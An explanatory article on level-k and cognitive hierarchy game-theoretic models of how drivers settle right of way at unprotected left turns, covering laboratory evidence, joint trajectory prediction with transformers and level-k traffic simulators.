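# Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of driver interaction, and their use in learned trajectory predictors

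## How two drivers settle who goes first

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models come from behavioural game theory, the study of how real people act when the outcome depends on what others do. Both assume that people think only a few steps ahead about what the other person will do, and that the number of steps varies from person to person. Economists used these models to explain choices in laboratory games. Engineers later used them to simulate drivers who want the same piece of road, and since 2023 researchers have built the idea into neural networks that forecast and plan the movement of cars. It is not obvious that the idea suits driving, because drivers mostly settle who goes first without speaking or crashing, and a model has to explain that agreement as well as the mistakes.

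In a country that drives on the right, a driver making an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic at a signal with no separate phase for left turns. If an oncoming driver heading straight through keeps going, the turning driver should wait. If the oncoming driver slows to leave a gap, the turning driver should take it, since otherwise both cars end up stopped. Likewise, the oncoming driver should keep going if the turning driver waits and slow down if the turning driver goes.

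The law requires the turning car to give way. In practice, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, some through drivers adjust their speed to keep a turning car from going first, while others brake to let it in. The turning driver therefore still has to guess what the through driver will do.

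### The crossing game

Game theorists would describe this as a game, which consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player, combining time, danger and annoyance. The numbers below are illustrative, and the turning driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Oncoming driver goes | Oncoming driver yields |
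|---|---|---|
| **Turning driver goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Turning driver yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both drivers go, each gets −10, which stands for anything from an emergency stop to a collision. If only one goes, that driver gets 3, and the other loses a few seconds but then has a clear road, which is worth 1. If both wait, they gain nothing and must start again. This is close to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses face, except that both swerving is a decent result in Chicken, while two drivers who wave each other on here do worse than if one of them had gone.

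Published models of the left turn have a similar structure. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of the displays that automated cars might show to other drivers, also uses a two-by-two table. It cautions that the strategies represent the drivers' initial intentions and may not match what they do over the next few seconds. Lian and colleagues use a larger table, in which the turning driver picks one of three accelerations and the through driver one of five. Each payoff is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and traffic-rule terms. They model only two players because, they say, a turning driver looks mainly at the first gap and the car nearest to it. The cars behind can be modeled as following the car ahead, and a busier scene can be split into pairs.

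The table also treats the two choices as simultaneous. This only requires that neither driver knows what the other is about to do, so it can hold even when the cars watch each other throughout the approach. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) uses this justification for a car turning right on red in front of cross traffic. If one driver visibly commits first, the choices are no longer simultaneous. In the table above, a driver who can commit to going gets 3 and leaves the other with 1, which is a reason to accelerate early and visibly.

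A **best response** is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others are expected to do. If the other driver goes, the payoff is 1 for yielding and −10 for going, so the best response is to yield. If the other driver yields, the payoff is 3 for going and 0 for yielding, so the best response is to go. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of actions, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. The crossing game has two Nash equilibria in which each driver picks a definite action. In one, the oncoming driver goes and the turning driver yields, and in the other, the roles are reversed.

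There is a third, in which both drivers are unpredictable. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes. Then

- going is worth −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 13*p*
- yielding is worth 1·*p* + 0·(1 − *p*) = *p*

A driver is willing to either go or yield only if the two have equal expected payoffs, so 3 − 13*p* = *p*, which gives *p* = 3/14, or about 21%. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with that probability, and neither can gain by changing.

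This equilibrium works poorly at a junction. Both drivers go in 9 encounters out of 196, about one in 22. Both wait in 62% of encounters, and exactly one goes in only 34%. Each driver's average payoff is 3/14, roughly 0.21, which is less than the 1 that a driver gets by reliably giving way. The equilibrium is also an odd description of people. The turning driver's payoffs determine how often the oncoming driver goes, because that probability must leave the turning driver indifferent between going and waiting. Suppose the turning driver is on a motorcycle and has a collision payoff of −100 instead of −10. The equilibrium probability that the oncoming car goes drops to 3/104, under 3%, while the motorcyclist goes exactly as often as before. Most people would expect at least some of the extra caution to come from the motorcyclist.

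### What equilibrium asks of drivers

A Nash equilibrium is a stable outcome, but its definition does not specify how drivers reach it. Lian and colleagues name two assumptions behind its use in traffic models: every driver picks the action that maximises payoff, and every driver understands the others' decision-making well enough to predict their actions. People often make the stronger claim that equilibrium requires common knowledge.

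A fact is mutual knowledge if everybody knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a pedestrian who causes a small traffic jam by crossing against a red light. The motorists all knew what the signal showed and wrongly assumed that the pedestrian did too.

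Common knowledge of the payoffs in the table, and of the fact that both drivers are rational, settles very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes Chicken and finds that all four outcomes remain possible, including the crash, and the same is true of the crossing game. The 3/14 figure is also a threshold, since a driver should go whenever the chance that the other goes seems lower than that. If both drivers are 90% sure that the other will yield, each expects 1.7 from going and 0.1 from yielding, so both go. Both reasoned correctly from wrong expectations, and they could not have discovered the mistake from the payoffs.

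What is missing is knowledge of each other's expectations. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much of it is needed, and it is less than the usual statement suggests. With two players it is enough that the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures about each other are mutually known. The conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium, and no infinite regress comes into it. Common knowledge enters only with three or more players, and even then what has to be commonly known is the conjectures. (On this reading the 21% need not describe a driver tossing a mental coin. It can be the other driver's uncertainty about a choice that is in fact definite.)

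With two drivers, equilibrium does not require common knowledge. The weaker condition is still hard for strangers to meet, since the turning driver would have to know what the oncoming driver expects the turning driver to do. Aumann and Brandenburger add that players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, while knowing very little. So when one car in traffic data goes and the other waits, the outcome is an equilibrium of the crossing game, but it is not evidence that either driver reasoned their way to it.

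The crossing game has two good equilibria, but the drivers disagree about which is better, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will play. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of how groups solve this kind of problem through convention, a regular pattern that everyone follows because everyone expects the others to follow it. Right of way fits the general idea, although the drivers' interests diverge more than Lewis's definition allows. A traffic light settles the order more firmly. It is an outside event to which both drivers tie their actions, an arrangement that Robert Aumann named a correlated equilibrium. A light that favoured each driver half the time would give both an average payoff of 2, nearly ten times what the mixed equilibrium gives them. At an unprotected left turn, the light doesn't determine which of the two drivers goes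 first, so they rely on the priority rule and whatever they can infer from each other's speed.

Researchers looked for alternatives to equilibrium because it can leave the outcome undetermined and because people may not behave that way. Sarkar and Czarnecki note that Nash equilibrium is known to predict people badly in many realistic settings. It seems likely to fail in driving too, because the task is demanding, there is very little time, and a driver choosing a path has in principle infinitely many to compare. They give the example of misjudging a light that is about to turn from amber to red, an error that a nearby automated car should allow for. Models of such limits are called models of bounded rationality. Some keep the equilibrium and add noise, so that drivers make mistakes but seldom serious ones. Level-k models instead limit the depth of reasoning. They start from a driver who ignores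 what others are thinking, and each higher level chooses the best response to the level below, which gives a definite prediction for each pairing of drivers. That prediction still has to be tested against real drivers. Sarkar and Czarnecki thought even the failure of Nash equilibrium should be checked this way before anyone relied on it.

### What a trajectory predictor does

An automated car approaching the same junction also has to guess what the other driver will do, usually with a trajectory predictor, a model that forecasts the future positions of road users from their past motion and a map. The input is a short history for each road user (position, and commonly heading, speed and type) together with the nearby lanes and other map elements. The output is several possible futures, each a path through time with a confidence score. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro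 and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the Argoverse 2 dataset, where a predictor receives 5 seconds of motion sampled ten times a second and produces six possible futures for the next 6 seconds. Training adjusts the network until its forecasts are close to how the recorded cars actually moved.

The simplest approach, called marginal prediction, is to forecast each car separately. In the crossing game, this can assign high probability to outcomes that never happen. Suppose that in recorded encounters of a certain kind, the oncoming car goes first 60% of the time and the turning car 40% of the time, and they never both go or both wait. Correct separate forecasts give the oncoming car a 60% probability of going and the turning car a 40% probability. If the two forecasts are combined as though they were independent, both cars go in 24% of the predicted scenes and both wait in another 24%,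 so nearly half of the predicted scenes never occur. The mixed equilibrium has the same defect because it also treats the drivers' choices as independent.

A car that plans using separate forecasts for each road user may brake hard unnecessarily or, worse, act on a false assumption. People still make separate forecasts for fairly good reasons. According to the review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), they scale to crowded scenes, and standard benchmarks score each road user individually. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, add that methods which model one vehicle at a time match the position of a real automated car, which cannot observe other road users' intentions.

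In joint prediction, each of the several predicted futures covers the whole scene. The oncoming car might go while the turning car waits in one future, and the reverse might happen in the next. *JPPD* (2026) samples the automated car's own path together with everyone else's, and produces a yielding outcome in one sample and a passing outcome in another. The paper notes that this does not make the model optimal in the game-theoretic sense. The model has learned which combinations occur, but it does not compute a best response.

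Joint prediction does not automatically remove collisions either. Konstantinidis and colleagues first used a network that forecasts each car separately, then combined the forecasts by multiplying their confidence scores and keeping the six most likely scenes. The collision rate among predicted cars was 0.94%. Training the same network to predict whole scenes lowered the rate only to 0.93% and made the predicted positions less accurate. A more elaborate decoder, the part of the network that turns its internal summary into paths, lowered it to 0.85%. Their generative models, which draw whole scenes at random from a learned distribution, predicted positions most accurately but had higher collision rates, from 1.1% to 1.7%. These figures cover only the predicted scene closest to the recording, so they probably make every model look better than it is.

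Most recent predictors are transformers, and the operation that defines a transformer is attention. The network first turns every car and every piece of lane into a list of numbers, called a token. From each token it computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. To update the turning car's token, the network compares that car's query with the key of every token in the scene, which yields a score for each, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new token is built from the average of all the values, using those weights. In symbols, with *q*, *k* and *v* for query, key and value and *d* for the length of the query and key lists,

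$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

If the scores after division by √*d* were 2 for the oncoming car, 1 for the lane ahead and 0 for a parked van, the weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The turning car's new token would then consist mostly of information about the oncoming car. Training sets the numbers that produce queries, keys and values, so nobody specifies which cars matter. In the network that Konstantinidis and colleagues started from, the keys and values also depend on the distance, direction and difference in heading between the two things compared.

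This operation lets the forecast for one car take into account where the other car has been, but it doesn't work out how the drivers will react to each other. The network just described uses attention throughout and still forecasts each car separately, as does Wayformer, a transformer that *Driving is a Game* (2025) lists among the marginal predictors. To make the two cars' futures fit together, a network must also compare those futures, and some networks do. *SHARP* (2026) starts from separate forecasts and then applies attention across all the cars and across the several possible futures of each. GameFormer, the 2023 transformer that brought level-k into this field, feeds the futures predicted at one decoding level into the next, as Zhang and Luo describe in *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Autonomous Driving Decision Making*.

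## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy theory and the laboratory evidence

Level-k reasoning is easiest to see in a guessing contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and should guess 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and one more step gives 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

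In a level-k model, each player has a reasoning level. A level-0 player follows a starting rule that ignores what others are thinking, such as picking at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Each player above level 0 therefore believes they are one step ahead of everybody else, which can't be true of all of them. The model still makes a prediction when a game has several equilibria, because the calculation starts at level 0 and ends after k steps.

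Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the contest for four rounds with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. In the sessions with a multiplier of two thirds, the first guesses averaged 36.7 with a median of 33, and nobody chose 0. With a multiplier of one half, the average fell to 27 and the median to 17, so people were responding to the rules. In both versions, almost half of the first guesses were close to step 1 or step 2, and only 6–10% were at step 3 or beyond. The best guess in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, so reasoning further would not have helped, and anyone who played the equilibrium would have lost.

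Guesses fell quickly over the four rounds. In the two-thirds sessions, the group medians started between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. Nagel found that people were not learning to think more deeply, since the most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, was still two steps. Most people moved their guesses in the direction that would have done better in the previous round, and on average 73% of the adjustments in a session fitted that rule. A group can therefore approach equilibrium without anyone reasoning further than before.

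### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-5 player in a level-k model believes that everyone else is at level 4. The most sophisticated players in such a model have the least accurate picture of the population. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead proposed that a player assumes others are spread over all the lower levels, in proportion to their true frequency. Players in this model still wrongly believe that nobody else reasons at their level or above.

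The model needs a distribution of levels, and Camerer and colleagues used the Poisson distribution. The share of people at level k is

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^k}{k!}$$

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. They chose it because each extra step strains working memory, so each level should be rarer relative to the one before it, and in this formula the ratio of level k to level k−1 is τ/k. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people are level-0, 33% level-1, 25% level-2, 13% level-3 and 7% higher still. A level-k player believes that the share at a lower level h is

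$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad h < k$$

In the guessing game, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 thinks that 40% of the others are level-0, guessing 50 on average, and 60% are level-1, guessing 33. The expected average is 40, so the player guesses 27, while a level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22. The models differ little here but much more when two drivers want the same piece of road.

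### Solving the crossing game

In the crossing game from the previous section, a driver does best to go whenever the other driver's chance of going is below 3/14, or about 21.4%. Suppose level-0 drivers always go, as if the road were empty.

Under level-k, a level-1 driver expects the other to go and therefore yields, for a payoff of 1 instead of −10. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield and therefore goes. This pattern continues at higher levels, with odd levels yielding and even levels going, so a higher level does not make a driver more careful or better at predicting others.

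Under the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-1 driver also yields. A level-2 driver expects the other to go with probability 0.223/(0.223 + 0.335) = 0.4. Going is then worth 3 − 13 × 0.4 = −2.2 and yielding is worth 0.4, so the level-2 driver yields too. A level-3 driver puts the probability at 0.28 and a level-4 driver at 0.24, and both yield. Higher-level drivers expect a smaller share of level-0 drivers, but never less than the true share, e^(−1.5) = 0.223. That is slightly more than 3/14, so every driver above level-0 yields.

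When drivers from this population meet at random, about 52% of them go under level-k, both drivers go in 28% of encounters, and the average payoff is −1.8. Under the cognitive hierarchy, only 22% go and both go in 5% of encounters. The population and payoffs are the same, so the difference comes entirely from what drivers believe about the levels below them. Neither result looks much like a working junction, since exactly one driver goes in 50% of encounters under level-k and in 35% under the cognitive hierarchy, where the usual failure is that both cars wait.

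A small increase in τ changes the cognitive hierarchy result. If τ exceeds about 1.54, level-0 drivers become rare enough that some high-level drivers decide to go. At τ = 1.6, level-5 drivers go, although they make up less than 2% of the population. The behavior assumed for level-0 drivers has a larger effect, as the table shows for τ = 1.5.

| What level-0 drivers do | Drivers who go, level-k | Both go, level-k | Drivers who go, cognitive hierarchy | Both go, cognitive hierarchy |
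|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 52% | 28% | 22% | 5% |
| Always yield | 48% | 23% | 33% | 11% |
| Toss a coin | 41% | 17% | 36% | 13% |
| Follow the priority rule | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, level-0 oncoming drivers go and level-0 turning drivers yield. Each level-1 driver's best response is to do the same, and so on up, so drivers at every level agree under both models. But the modeller has built this agreement into level-0. This makes it hard to use level-k to explain how drivers settle who goes first, because the higher levels add nothing if level-0 drivers know the convention, and many encounters stay unsettled if they don't.

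The market entry game, studied in the laboratory, has a similar structure. Players decide at the same moment whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entrants earn 1 if the number who enter is within the market's capacity and 0 otherwise, and players who stay out earn 0.5. Groups come surprisingly close to capacity without communicating. Camerer and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's reaction to his own pilot experiments: "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." They also report that too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

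The cognitive hierarchy reproduces both facts. Higher-level players fill the gaps they expect lower-level players to leave, almost as if they moved later, while level-0 players keep entering at random. In the level-k model, choices alternate from one level to the next, as in the crossing game. Odd levels enter only the markets with room for more than half the players, and even levels enter only the smaller ones. Predicted entry therefore jumps once at the halfway point, whereas real entry rises smoothly. This is probably the best laboratory reason to prefer the cognitive hierarchy for conflicts over road space. However, the value of τ that fitted the entry games was only 0.73. If level-0 drivers always go, the cognitive hierarchy with that value predicts that 48% of drivers go and that both go in 23% of encounters.

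### Adding noise

Both models so far have players choose the best response every time. Real people slip, and they slip more often when it costs them little. A quantal response captures this with the logit formula

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, u(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda\, u(a'))}$$

where u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and λ (lambda) is the precision parameter. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response.

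For a level-1 driver who expects the other driver to go, yielding is worth 11 more than going. This driver still goes about 10% of the time with λ = 0.2, but almost never with λ = 1. For a level-2 driver who allows for that 10%, going is worth 1.7 and yielding 0.1, so with λ = 0.2 this driver goes 58% of the time. A noiseless level-2 driver always goes, so noise weakens the alternation between levels.

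Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson combined noisy responses with levels of reasoning in 1994, in a model now called quantal level-k. Their level-1 players respond quantally to random play, and their level-2 players respond quantally to level-1 play. The model has five parameters: two for the shares of the levels, two for the players' precisions, and one for level-2 players' belief about level-1 precision, which may be wrong. In a quantal cognitive hierarchy, players also respond quantally, but their beliefs are spread over all lower levels.

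The value of the precision parameter λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If λ is right for payoffs in cents, the right value for payoffs in dollars is 100 times as large. A λ estimated in a laboratory therefore can't be applied to a payoff table that combines seconds of delay with the risk of a crash.

### How well the models fit

Stahl and Wilson's 1995 experiment had 48 people play 12 matrix games without feedback, for points that raised their chance of a cash prize. Besides level-1 and level-2 players, the model allowed for a "worldly" type, who expects to meet a mixture of simple players and equilibrium players. With this type included, there was evidence for worldly players and almost none for level-2 players. Later reviews differ on level-0 players, with one describing little evidence of them and another putting Stahl and Wilson's own estimate at 17%, with a range from 6% to 30%.

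Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in a much wider collection of games. Across 24 guessing-game samples, the median was 1.30 and the mean 1.61. Across 60 estimates from matrix games, entry games and games with mixed equilibria, the median was 1.55, and the middle half ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Estimates varied widely between groups, from around 0 to 0.1 for community college students to 1.0 for chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. They proposed 1.5 as a reasonable general guess.

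They also calculated how much a player would gain by best-responding to a theory's forecast, which is close to what matters for an automated car. Across five datasets, players using the cognitive hierarchy's forecast would have gained between 17% and 71% of what perfect foresight would have gained, and players using the equilibrium forecast between −4% and 39%. The cognitive hierarchy model failed in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose the equilibrium action although no number of thinking steps leads to it. The best fit for those games set τ to zero, which treats everyone as choosing at random.

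A weakness of the guessing game as evidence for levels is that a different kind of reasoning produces almost the same guesses. Someone who rules out guesses that can never be best, and then best-responds to a random choice from the rest, lands near 22 after one round of ruling out and near 15 after two, just as level-2 and level-3 players do. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. Each of 88 people played 16 two-person games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. Each player had a target, a lower limit and an upper limit, and earned more the closer the guess came to the target times the partner's guess. Suppose you have limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 0.7, and your partner has limits of 100 and 500 and a target of 1.5. At level-1 you expect your partner to guess 300,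 the middle of their range, so you guess 0.7 × 300 = 210. At level-2 you expect your partner to aim for 1.5 times 500, the middle of your range. That is 750, which is above your partner's upper limit, so you expect a guess of 500 and you guess 0.7 × 500 = 350.

The games gave people between 200 and 800 possible whole-number answers, so repeatedly matching a rule exactly by luck is very unlikely. Forty-three of the 88 people matched one rule to within half a unit in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty were level-1, 12 were level-2, 3 were level-3, and 8 played the equilibrium. This is the most direct evidence that some people reason as the theory describes, and it supports level-k in particular. The other 45 people didn't follow any rule so clearly. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could classify 55 of the 88 when they also used records of which numbers people had looked up on screen, but the other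 33 still didn't reliably fit any rule.

Predicting behavior in new games is a harder test of a model than fitting data it has already seen. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published datasets, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They estimated each model on nine tenths of the games, scored it on the rest, and repeated this over many random splits. Nash equilibrium predicted poorly. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. When they added random errors to the equilibrium model and fitted it, noise still accounted for well over half of its predictions. Plain level-k with an error rate and the cognitive hierarchy model performed about equally well, and quantal level-k generally beat both.

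Data from matrix games barely distinguish level-k from the cognitive hierarchy, yet in the crossing game one model gives collision-type outcomes 28% of the time and the other 5%. An engineer therefore can't choose between them for a junction from their average laboratory scores. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added noise to both models, the evidence leaned towards the cognitive hierarchy. In two-parameter versions with identical noise, the cognitive hierarchy made the held-out choices about 10^110.5 times as likely as random guessing did, and level-k about 10^106.9 times. The difference is small compared with the improvement both offer over guessing, but well outside the margin of error.

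Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates also contradicted the τ value of 1.5. For the noiseless cognitive hierarchy, τ lay between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. The quantal level-k estimates put 32% of people at level-0, 42% at level-1 and 26% at level-2. The researchers recommended a quantal cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 as a starting point, where λ applies to payoffs in cents. The level-0 share is large, given that many studies had assumed such players were negligible or existed only in the minds of others. Some of them may be people whose behaviour the models fail to describe. Wright and Leyton-Brown considered this explanation but thought the share too stable across models to dismiss.

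*General Social Agents* (2025) still used the older estimate, τ = 1.5, in the cognitive hierarchy model that served as its benchmark for 1,500 games. Nobody had yet played those games, so the literature was the only basis for choosing a value.

A more basic objection is that a level-k player's behaviour changes only when the best response changes. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes two three-player games whose payoffs differ but whose level-k predictions are the same. In both, level-1 players choose one action and all higher levels choose another. People's stated beliefs did not differ significantly between the two games, but their choices did (p < 0.001), which the model can't explain. Likewise, in the crossing game, lowering the payoff for a collision from −10 to −100 doesn't change the level-k predictions when level-0 drivers always go, because the best responses stay the same. Quantal versions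 of the model do predict a change, because their choice probabilities depend on how much payoff a mistake loses.

### Whether a person has a level

An automated car could infer a driver's level from one encounter and use it in the next only if people keep the same level from one situation to another. In Stahl and Wilson's 1995 experiment, 35 of the 48 participants seemed stable, but the test was lenient. It estimated each person's type from nine games and counted the person as stable if the other three games left at least a 15% probability of the same type.

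Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested more strictly whether a person's level is stable across games. Their subjects played four undercutting games, a new kind of matrix game, and six of the guessing games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used. The researchers estimated each subject's level separately in each game. The overall distribution of levels resembled that in earlier studies. Individual levels were moderately consistent across the undercutting games, but not at all across the guessing games. They found no correlation between subjects' levels in the two families of games, and how two people ranked in one family did not predict how they ranked in the other. Quizzes meant to measure strategic ability or general intelligence mostly failed to predict levels too.

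Georganas and colleagues also found far fewer people who matched the level-k guesses exactly than Costa-Gomes and Crawford had. They attribute this to the earlier experiment's instructions, which included long explanations and a test that made people calculate best responses before they started. This may have taught some of them the method that the experiment then detected. When Georganas and colleagues changed one guessing game so that a single guess was best whatever the partner did, very few people chose it. They think people have many rules of thumb and that the situation determines which one they use. Level-k is one of these rules, and a payoff matrix on a page, which drivers never see, is likely to bring it out.

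*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models depth as a choice. People act as if they weigh the effort of another step of thought against what it might gain them, so depth changes with the payoffs. Camerer and colleagues had seen hints of this in one guessing game, where τ was roughly twice as high when the prize was four times larger. The implication for driving is ambiguous, because the high stakes at a junction should make people think further, but they have almost no time to do so.

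### Choosing level-0

As the table showed, every prediction above level-0 depends on what level-0 does. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) makes this dependence explicit in its definitions. Besides the game, a level-k prediction requires a distribution over levels and a level-0 behaviour, and the theory supplies neither. *ElementaryNet* (2025), which uses a neural network to learn non-strategic behaviour from data, stresses that a poor choice of level-0 behaviour harms predictions for both the level-0 players and everyone who responds to them.

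Economists have mostly avoided the problem by letting level-0 players choose uniformly at random, which Camerer and colleagues called a placeholder. This gives every action some probability, so no observed choice is ever impossible under the model. The assumption is fairly natural in abstract laboratory games but much less so for drivers, who don't pick at random between braking and accelerating.

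Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, searched a large space of alternatives for a better level-0 model. The one they recommend gives extra weight to actions according to four yes-or-no features calculated from a game's payoffs, and it made several models much more accurate. In a talk on an earlier version, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2014) said that a level-0 player, unlike a level-1 player, has no explicit beliefs about how the others will act. Their candidate features included whether an action could lead to the player's own highest payoff, whether it was best in the worst case, and whether it could lead to the least unfair outcome.

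These features disagree in the crossing game. An optimist goes, because only going can earn 3. A pessimist yields, because yielding earns at least 0 and going can lose 10. Fairness doesn't help, since the two drivers get equal payoffs if both go or both yield. So a modeller can defend either of the table's first two rows with ordinary rules of thumb, and the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 22% or 33% of drivers go, depending on the choice. Engineers who model traffic also have to choose a level-0 driver, and usually build a simple automatic one. If such a model matches recorded traffic well, the match may be due to the automatic driver rather than the reasoning above it, and testing the level-0 driver alone would show which.

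### From the laboratory to the road

These experiments suggest that people often don't play equilibrium when they meet a game for the first time, that most of those who reason about others go one or two steps, and that the number of steps varies from person to person. The experimenters could establish this because they fixed the payoffs and told the players about them. Researchers studying drivers have to estimate the payoffs from the same behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. For example, a driver who goes instead of yielding may be level-2, level-0, or someone who reasons carefully but is in a great hurry.

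The small number of actions makes levels even harder to identify. Costa-Gomes and Crawford needed 16 games per person, with hundreds of possible guesses in each, to tell the levels apart. The crossing game has only two actions, and under level-k "go" fits levels 0, 2, 4 and so on equally well, so a single recorded left turn gives almost no evidence of how deeply anyone thought. Richer data such as speeds and distances may help, but only if the levels predict different values for them.

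The laboratory work also deliberately studies first encounters without feedback, to separate reasoning from learning, whereas most drivers have made thousands of left turns, although nearly always against strangers. Nagel's groups moved most of the way towards equilibrium within four rounds by making small corrections, and drivers could have formed their habits in the same way. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that equilibrium may matter more in repeated play, though they also note evidence against this.

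Drivers also make a series of decisions at a junction. Sarkar and Czarnecki model this as a new game every second, with each driver planning five seconds ahead. This makes the laboratory models usable, but if each game starts afresh, whatever a driver learned about the other in the previous second can affect the next game only through the cars' positions and speeds.

*Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) notes that both theories were built for games in which everyone moves once, and extends the cognitive hierarchy to games with several stages, where players can learn about each other's levels from earlier moves. In the crossing game, a level-2 driver starts with a 40% probability that the other driver is level-0 and won't stop. Suppose that 80% of level-1 drivers are visibly braking by the time they are 40 metres away, and that level-0 drivers never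 brake. If the other driver is braking, they can't be level-0, and the level-2 driver should go. If they aren't, the probability that they are level-0 rises from 40% to 77%, and the level-2 driver should keep waiting. The one-shot version can't represent drivers settling who goes first by watching each other.

A level-2 driver in a standard level-k model is certain from the start that the other driver is level-1, so if the other car unexpectedly keeps coming, the level-2 driver has no other explanation to consider. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) argues that level-k can still be extended workably to games with several moves. It also suggests that cognitive hierarchy models may suit familiar situations, because their players know the true proportions of the levels below them, which people could have learned from experience, while level-k may suit new situations. On that view,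 a cognitive hierarchy would be the better model of a left turn on the way to work, and level-k would be better for a first encounter with an unfamiliar kind of junction.

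## Simulated traffic built from level-k drivers

Before an automated car enters real traffic, its developers want to test it with drivers who react to it. Recorded traffic can't provide this, because the recorded cars follow the same paths whatever the new car does. In the late 2010s, Nan Li, Ran Tian, Ilya Kolmanovsky, Anouck Girard and colleagues at the University of Michigan, working with Yildiray Yildiz at Bilkent University in Ankara, began to fill simulators with level-k drivers instead. A level-k model specifies an action for every driver in every situation, and drivers with the same goals can behave quite differently if they are assigned different levels.

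Tian, Li and colleagues built the fullest level-k traffic simulation in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), covering four-way junctions, T-junctions and roundabouts, all without traffic lights. A related model, *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), had treated each pair of cars as a leader and a follower. Every car in that model used the same kind of strategy, whereas level-k let the engineers mix driving styles.

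### From a payoff table to a moving car

Drivers in Tian and colleagues' simulator choose among six actions four times a second, whereas drivers in the crossing game choose once between two. They can keep going, accelerate or slow down at 2.5 m/s², brake hard at 5 m/s², or steer left or right at 45 degrees a second. The model describes each car by its position, speed, heading and a target point in the lane the driver wants to reach.

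The payoff becomes a reward that the driver collects at every step, a weighted sum of six terms.

| What the term measures | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision: a 5 m × 2 m box around the car overlaps another car's box | −1 if so | 1000 |
| Leaving the road | −1 if so | 500 |
| Too close: a larger box, 8 m × 2.4 m, overlaps another car's | −1 if so | 100 |
| Crossing into oncoming traffic or the wrong lane | −1 if so | 50 |
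| Distance to the target point | minus the distance in metres | 5 |
| Speed | speed in m/s | 1 |

With these weights, a predicted collision carries the same penalty as being 200 metres further from the target, and coming too close carries the same penalty as being 20 metres further. The engineers chose the weights themselves and noted that one could estimate them from traffic data instead.

A driver looks four steps (one second) ahead and compares all 6⁴ = 1,296 possible sequences of actions. Rewards count for 20% less with each further step. The driver carries out only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. One second is just long enough for the driver to foresee a collision and stop, because speeds in the model never exceed 5 m/s (about 11 mph) and hard braking from that speed takes exactly four steps.

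To compare sequences, the driver must predict what the other cars will do, and the prediction depends on the driver's level. A level-0 driver maximises the reward while treating every other car as a stationary obstacle. A level-1 driver works out each other car's level-0 plan and chooses the best response to those plans. A level-2 driver responds in the same way to the other cars' level-1 plans, which it must first work out from every car's level-0 plan.

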